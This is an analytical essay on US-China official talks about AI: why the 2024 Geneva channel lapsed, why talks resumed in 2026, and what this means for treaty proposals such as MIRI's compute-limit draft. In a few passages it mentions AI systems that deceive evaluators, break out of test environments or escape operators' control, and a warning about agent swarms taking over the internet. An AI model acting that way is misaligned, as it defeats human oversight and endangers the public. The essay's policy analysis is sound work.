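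By contrast, the leaders did reach an agreement on hacking in 2015, but it failed. During Xi's state visit that year, each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support online theft of commercial secrets to benefit its own companies. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, since it depended on the thief's intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. Rivalry had not prevented the leaders from agreeing on a sensitive technical subject, but it left them with no way to enforce the agreement.

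A channel can also exist for decades without working in an emergency. In 1998 the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, which War on the Rocks compares with the American-Soviet hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans and Soviets used their hotline dozens of times. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan.

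The link between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, and China did not use it during Pelosi's visit. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that flew over the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call and the Chinese military did not connect it. China refused even though it had agreed to the lines and kept them in place. These refusals are strong evidence for a structural view of what happens during a crisis, but much weaker evidence about why routine talks lapse.

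Climate talks offer another comparison. American and Chinese climate officials met on 8 and 9 May 2024 and committed to continuing their talks, according to *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). The AI delegations met in Geneva five days later and made no such commitment. The climate officials had been meeting for years and shared a technical vocabulary. But their commitment depended on the next president's interest, and Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office.

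### Rank and ministry

Bessent and He Lifeng's rank probably mattered more than expertise in getting the New York session held. They could add AI to a meeting they were already holding, and their leaders had told them to. None of the three officials who led the delegations in Geneva in 2024 could have settled a dispute over chip controls or ordered another ministry to cooperate.

Seniority does less to keep a channel going. Officers far junior to Bessent and He have maintained the maritime talks, because each military has staff whose regular work includes preparing the next meeting. After January 2025, nobody in Washington had the job of preparing the next meeting on AI.

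The Asia Society notes a further difficulty, which is that the official who leads a Chinese delegation may not be the one whose advice matters most to Xi. He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo and has influence over the state planning commission through people he has worked with, but Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. The internet regulator reports to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so its warnings about AI are likely to reach Xi quickly. He Lifeng can open a discussion of loss of control over AI, but he would need other powerful officials to act on it.

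The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, which are held often and which neither government can easily abandon because both economies depend on them. Trade is also absent from Kimmel's list of the dialogues that China suspended in 2022. The drawback is that negotiators have to divide their time between AI and tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. The Korea Times article argues for keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest so that neither side can use it as a bargaining chip. The two governments held separate AI talks in 2024, and when those lapsed, nobody noticed for months.

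### A shared fright

After Anthropic briefed the US government on Mythos, Trump's officials went from ignoring AI talks with China to proposing a channel. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the change had happened in "the past few weeks". Neither rivalry nor the 2024 election explains why the talks resumed, because by the spring of 2026 the trade truce was six months old and both leaders were still in power.

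Fear can bring rival governments together even if they don't trust each other, because each can act in its own interest. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said he was struck that Chinese officials now admitted the technology was moving faster than their government could keep up with, a complaint he had heard in Washington for 15 or 20 years.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese institutions also became more worried. A national standards committee has issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which names systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is guidance and does not give outside evaluators a legal right to watch training. Concordia AI, a research group, found that Chinese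 researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. However, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any model in the past year, according to The Korea Times.

The number of papers began rising well before Mythos, so the change in China was more gradual than the change in Washington. In January and February 2026, Chinese scholars had also called for the official talks to resume. Alarm over Mythos seems to have influenced the American government most, and the Chinese government may already have been willing to talk.

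Center suggests another reason for the change in China. He told WVIA that the country now has several capable models, which gives its leaders confidence. If he is right, the structural explanation accounts for part of the restart, because a country that has nearly caught up has less reason to fear that a proposed limit would leave it far behind. Daniel Remler's report of Chinese engineers in despair over Mythos suggests the opposite. Both could be true, since an official can be confident in China's current models and alarmed by the next American one.

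The fright that got the two governments talking was partly an accident. Anthropic could have produced such a model a year earlier or later, and Bessent might not have taken the threat to banks so seriously. Over a longer period, though, competition between American and Chinese developers to build more capable systems, which had also made the two governments suspicious of each other, made it likely that some company would produce one. The White House had written in July 2025 that it expected dangerous abilities to appear in American models first.

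In March 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced systems, as Camp and Bachman recall. That November, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. Both official meetings therefore followed a wave of alarm in the United States. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the talks may lapse again when the alarm fades. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 renewed the alarm just when preparations had slowed.

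### Holding talks and reaching agreement

Separating whether talks take place from what they can achieve reduces the conflict between the two explanations. A meeting demands little of either government, so small changes in staff or priorities can decide whether it happens. Rivalry matters much more when the two governments try to agree on restricting either country's AI, because that would require major concessions.

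A government can want talks even if it doesn't want an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that the United States should keep talking because it learns from the talks where China is going with AI (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Her reason reflects rivalry, since she wanted to understand China's weaknesses partly in order to exploit them. Kimmel adds less admirable reasons. Either government may want to announce a result after a difficult summit, look responsible, or delay binding rules.

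Kimmel also asked two small groups of experts to rate twelve possible subjects for the talks by importance and chance of progress. The first group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the second was six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

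The survey can't show what experts in general think, because it covered only thirteen people, most of whom Kimmel knew. It also included no Chinese officials. But the respondents who had negotiated with China expected the least, even on subjects they considered important. The structural explanation predicts roughly this about agreements, though the low expectations could also reflect fatigue, or the habits of people who remember the talks that failed.

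The talks that resumed in 2026 match what Center and Singer expected. The summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), although American officials had announced plans for an incident channel before the leaders met. Nobody proposed a limit on what either country could build. Center and Singer recommend much the same agenda for different reasons. Center, who blames Chinese strategy for the failure in Geneva, thinks the two countries could still cooperate on a few narrow risks where their interests coincide. Singer, who thinks conditions have improved since 2024, also rules out a grand bargain.

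The narrow agenda is only weak evidence for the structural explanation, because diplomats usually begin with easy subjects and the New York session was the new dialogue's first. The evidence would be stronger if the talks were still limited to notification and general exchanges after several years of regular, well-prepared meetings.

Chinese commentators have asked for more despite their suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian has proposed consequences for a government that fails to report an incident, which is more demanding than anything the American government has publicly suggested.

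### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence about the gap is probably still in government files. Records from the last months of 2024 would show whether either side proposed a date for the second round and, if so, who turned it down and why. A Chinese refusal because of chip controls would strongly support the structural explanation. The absence of any proposed date, or an exchange that stopped when the US administration changed, would support the contingent explanation.

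Future events will also help to tell the two apart, especially these:

- A change of personnel. If Bessent or He leaves his post and the dialogue continues under a successor, the channel will have overcome the weakness that made it lapse in 2025. If it stops, the reason will be the same as before.
- New chip controls with no other dispute at the time. If China postpones AI sessions after each tightening and resumes them after each relaxation, rivalry over technology is driving the timetable.
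- A crisis over Taiwan. China's treatment of the AI talks would show whether it regards them as something to suspend in protest, like the arms control talks in 2024, or as something too useful to lose.
- A long period without a frightening new model or accident. If both governments keep meeting anyway, the fright of 2026 will have left an institution behind it.
- The first serious AI incident. An unanswered call would mean that the AI channel had gone the way of the earlier hotlines, whatever the reason for the gap.

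The earliest test is the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If Trump and Xi do not extend it but their officials still discuss AI, the dialogue will no longer depend entirely on the trade negotiations that revived it.

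## What the gap and the restart imply for plans that begin with a treaty

In November 2025, when the two governments had not held official talks on AI for a year and a half, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty for them to sign. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed halting progress towards systems substantially smarter than people until researchers know how to build them safely, which could take decades. They wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

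### The plans and their shared premises

MIRI's draft limits the computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. It sets no restrictions below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report its code and data to a joint technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek used about four times that amount for its R1 model, so the ban would stop companies in both countries from training models as large as some they have already released.

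To enforce the limits, the two countries would track AI chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would have to run continuously for two years to reach the banned amount of computation, while 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. The signatories would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, launch targeted military strikes.

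ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a similar halt in *A Narrow Path*. Its plan starts with national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. The plan only partly begins with a treaty. Governments could pass the laws on their own, but the opening phase also includes an international treaty, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique written for a policy exercise run by the research group Apart.

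The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. It recommends a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move gradually towards superintelligence under outside scrutiny, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin". Other proposals exist; for example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty built on a computing threshold.

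The plans differ in how much they would stop, but they all require the two governments to enter talks and stay in them, agree that the danger is serious enough to justify limits, finish in time, and be able to check each other's compliance.

### Keeping both governments at the table

The New York session showed that the two governments can resume official talks on AI after a long break, but running a treaty would require much more. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. A country suspected of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry. In 2026 the same two governments needed 18 weeks to hold one session that their presidents had already agreed on.

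MIRI does not expect the United States and China to sign the draft treaty straight away. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which the two presidents first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits would follow.

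The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs to the second of these stages. The governments skipped the first stage apart from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which Scher and colleagues count as a foundation for it. A promise about cyberattacks would be difficult, because American officials already accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure and the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking did not last.

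The gap gives treaty advocates one good argument. The Geneva channel could lapse without anyone deciding to end it, because it had no staff, schedule or obligations. A treaty creates all three, and a government that wants to leave has to say so. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. However, a government determined to leave might ignore those terms. MIRI cites North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

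### Agreeing on the danger, and on the terms

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Both have become more worried since, mostly about hacking and agents that escape their operators' control. MIRI's proposed treaty is based on a much larger claim, that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The team argues that a government could support a halt for other reasons, since it would also reduce terrorism with AI-designed weapons, mass unemployment and the risk of war between states competing for the technology.

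A government that mainly fears hackers has easier options than a treaty. It can test models before release, restrict who uses them and ask companies to repair their software. The Trump administration chose such measures in 2026 and kept most of them voluntary.

Eight days before the New York session, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

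Neither government welcomed the idea. Asked about the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

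The Chinese answer is hard to interpret because Amodei had combined two proposals, chip controls and a slowdown. Officials in Beijing could reject the controls without having decided anything about a slowdown, and no American official has offered them a slowdown without the controls. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described the problem from China's side. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

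Trump's objection is broader. In Shenzhen he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, a phrase that might leave room for a deal between two countries. But according to Interfax-Ukraine, he also rejected anything else that could control or restrain the technology, which would include a cap on training. His statements don't reliably predict what he will accept later, though, since his administration went from ignoring AI talks to proposing them within weeks. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

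Even two governments that feared the same thing would have to bargain over who gives up what. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists questions such as who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, and who inspects sites linked to the military. He argues that the AI Futures Project's plan would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that those are the concessions American leaders would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Chinese leaders.

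Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". They accept the loss because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. An American official who doubts that danger will see only the loss, so a debate about terms soon becomes one about how dangerous AI is.

### How much AI changes while governments wait

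The Geneva and New York meetings were 859 days apart, or about 28 months. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Estimates of how quickly that length doubles range from about four months to about seven. Between the meetings, it would have doubled four times at the slower rate, a 16-fold increase, and seven times at the faster rate, an increase of about 130-fold.

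If the best system could finish a ten-minute task when the delegations met in Geneva, its successors could have finished tasks of between two hours 40 minutes and nearly 22 hours by the New York session. This range is extrapolated from a trend, tasks this long are hard to measure reliably, and task length is only a rough indicator of danger. But a delegation that prepared its position in 2024 would have been negotiating over very different systems in 2026.

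Earlier arms control negotiations took as long or longer. The table gives the time each took to reach signature, and the last column shows how many times the length of tasks AI can complete would double in the same period, first at seven months per doubling and then at four.

| Negotiation | Began | Signed | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | 57 months | 8 to 14 |
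| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first US draft) | July 1968 | 34 months | 5 to 9 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | November 1981 | December 1987 | 72 months | 10 to 18 |
| Strategic weapons (START I) | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | 15 to 27 |
| US–China AI talks, first to second meeting | May 2024 | No treaty under negotiation | 28 months | 4 to 7 |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the START talks as intermittent, and the other negotiations also had slow periods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than six years to negotiate if counted from the UN General Assembly's call for such a treaty in 1961. Signing a treaty did not bring it into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the US Senate never approved SALT II, the strategic weapons treaty that President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979.

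These comparisons partly favour treaty advocates. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and the two sides did not resume nuclear negotiations until March 1985. They signed the INF Treaty 33 months later, so a long break does not rule out an agreement. Negotiators could also work quickly when leaders wanted a result. In July 1963, after years of deadlock, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of the test ban in less than two weeks.

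But nuclear negotiators could tolerate the delay because their subject changed slowly. Officials could count a missile in 1987 much as they had in 1981. Each year, AI developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Over 28 months that compounds to a factor of about 13. If the governments had agreed on MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in Geneva, they would have had to lower it to about 8 × 10²² by the New York session to keep the same systems out of reach, and cut the limit of 16 chips to little more than one.

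The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop this erosion, but they cannot work until both countries enforce them. The longer the governments wait, the lower the starting limit has to be and the more ordinary computers it covers.

The plans also come with rough deadlines. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If negotiations began in September 2026 and took as long as those on the INF treaty, they would end in September 2032, in time for only the latest of these dates. The governments have not started negotiating limits.

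### Checking compliance

The location of large data centres is the easiest thing to check, because satellites can see them and facilities with hundreds of thousands of chips use as much electricity as a small city. Most advanced chips also pass through a few companies, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines. Scher and colleagues think governments could start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day of the agreement, and would need about two years to find the small ones. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of them are.

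Research is harder to monitor than chips. The team proposes interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. An inspector would have to judge whether a conversation or a small experiment was part of a banned line of work.

The talks so far offer little help with verification. Neither government has offered a way to verify the Lima statement, and some Chinese experts worry that joint model evaluations would be a cover for spying. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that show what the chips are computing. When American officials considered location tracking for exported chips in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain itself. Chinese officials might accept such mechanisms under a treaty that applied equally to American chips, but nobody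 has tested this.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines how an agreement might fail inside China even if its leaders signed sincerely. ControlAI's plan relies on politically independent regulators, which China's system does not provide. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth, might protect a favoured laboratory. During an air pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A company could also train several models that each stay under the limit and then merge them.

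As a hopeful precedent, the critique notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China together with Chinese agencies that are part of ministries rather than independent. It therefore recommends competent, centrally supervised regulators, supported by foreign training and equipment that would also let outsiders see what happens locally.

According to the critique, the central government's own incentives are likely to be a greater problem. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but once it can make enough of its own, it would lose little by leaving. Each tightening of American controls gives it another reason to become self-sufficient, and the supply chain MIRI's checks depend on would then run partly through Chinese factories. The critique also suggests that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle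 to governing AI. Government testing of American models is still voluntary.

### Waiting for a crisis

Some people say that governments will never want such a treaty. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until they suddenly have it, and that "an alarming crisis or near miss" could change minds about AI. The spring of 2026 provides some evidence for this, as alarm over Mythos led Trump's officials to propose talks.

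However, the fright over Mythos produced a conversation and an unfinished plan for an incident channel. Neither it nor the later attack on Hugging Face led either government to propose a limit on its own developers. Mythos frightened officials because it could hack banks, and they could respond to that threat without slowing AI development. A more serious event might have a larger effect, but there is no example on record.

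The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best historical case for the crisis theory. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months later and signed the test ban in August 1963. But their negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and knew where they disagreed. They could not agree on how many inspections of suspected underground explosions each side would allow, so the treaty left underground tests out.

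The crisis gave leaders a reason to finish a negotiation that was well advanced. MIRI's draft is an attempt at the same kind of preparation, and Scher and colleagues say they want to have measures ready when leaders are willing to act. One nonprofit's draft can supply wording and technical options, but American officials can't learn from it which clauses the Chinese government would refuse, and the official talks have not yet covered any clauses.

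A warning could also come too late for the plan as written. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before anyone builds a dangerous system, because if a system could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control the use of models, which would mean monitoring far more people more intrusively. An event alarming enough to change Trump's mind might well involve such a system.

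### Hotlines, limits and narrow agreements

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the talks will continue without leading to a treaty. He told AFP that the two countries were "very, very unlikely" to reach a sweeping deal or an arms control treaty on AI any time soon, The Straits Times reported before the Shenzhen meeting. Everything the two governments have published since Geneva is consistent with his view. They have agreed to talk, to tell each other about some accidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments requires a company to change what it builds.

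In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on a hotline first, and they signed the test ban 46 days later, so a modest first step does not rule out later limits. But unlike the Soviet and American negotiators, Chinese and American officials have no parallel talks on limits that a good relationship could help them finish.

For now, supporters of a treaty and supporters of narrow deals would ask the two governments to do similar things. Scher and colleagues, who support a treaty, list AI hotlines among the steps that governments could take immediately, along with joint standards for testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The two groups disagree about the final goal and about whether these steps would help reach it.

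The argument that smaller agreements would help prepare for a treaty is mainly practical. To exchange reports of accidents, officials have to define an accident, decide who answers the call and learn how the other side tests its models. Treaty inspectors would need all of this. Advance notice of large training runs would go further, because each government would first have to find out what its own companies were doing. Each government could also see whether the other kept small promises before relying on it to keep large ones.

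The test ban shows what can go wrong with this approach. The partial ban ended Soviet, American and British tests in the atmosphere, at sea and in space, which removed the fallout that had alarmed the public. The three countries continued to test underground for almost three decades. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force. A narrow AI deal could likewise reduce the most visible danger and, with it, the pressure to limit the others.

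An incident channel is weak as a first step because it only starts to work after something has gone wrong, as Abiri pointed out in Caixin. Scher and colleagues would add that some accidents can't be reported afterwards, because nobody would be left to receive the report. Supporters of narrow deals can answer that the alternative on offer is no agreement, since neither government is choosing between an incident channel and MIRI's treaty.

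### Getting ahead first

Some people think the United States should secure its lead before it negotiates. Anthropic argued in an essay about where the two countries might stand in 2028 that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms. Bessent made a similar argument in May 2026, when he said the United States could hold talks because it was ahead.

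The record does not support a simple link between an American lead in AI and American willingness to talk. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, when its officials showed no interest in talks on AI. Mythos increased the American lead in hacking, but it brought Trump's officials into talks because it frightened them. A lead may make talks easier to defend in Washington. But Chinese leaders may talk more readily when they are catching up, as Seth Center suggested, so a larger American lead could make Washington more willing to talk and Beijing less.

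MIRI's main objection to racing ahead of China is that a lead provides so little time. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, says racing would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

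Supporters of a US lead can reply that six months is better than nothing, that chip controls might extend it, and that a treaty China might break would leave the United States worse off than a lead it can defend by itself. MIRI's draft treaty deals with cheating partly through the threat of force. Proposals to deter superintelligence by sabotage rely entirely on that threat, without any treaty. MIRI would still rather have countries agree in advance on when force is justified.

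Amodei wanted American companies to keep a lead over Chinese ones and both to slow down together. Chip controls are supposed to make that lead large enough for American companies to slow down. The slowdown also requires Chinese companies to take part, but Chinese officials cite the controls as their reason for doubting that the United States wants cooperation. Amodei could have offered to relax the controls in exchange for limits that inspectors could check, a bargain like the "chips for safety" one that both sides rejected in 2024. Neither government proposed reviving that bargain in September 2026.
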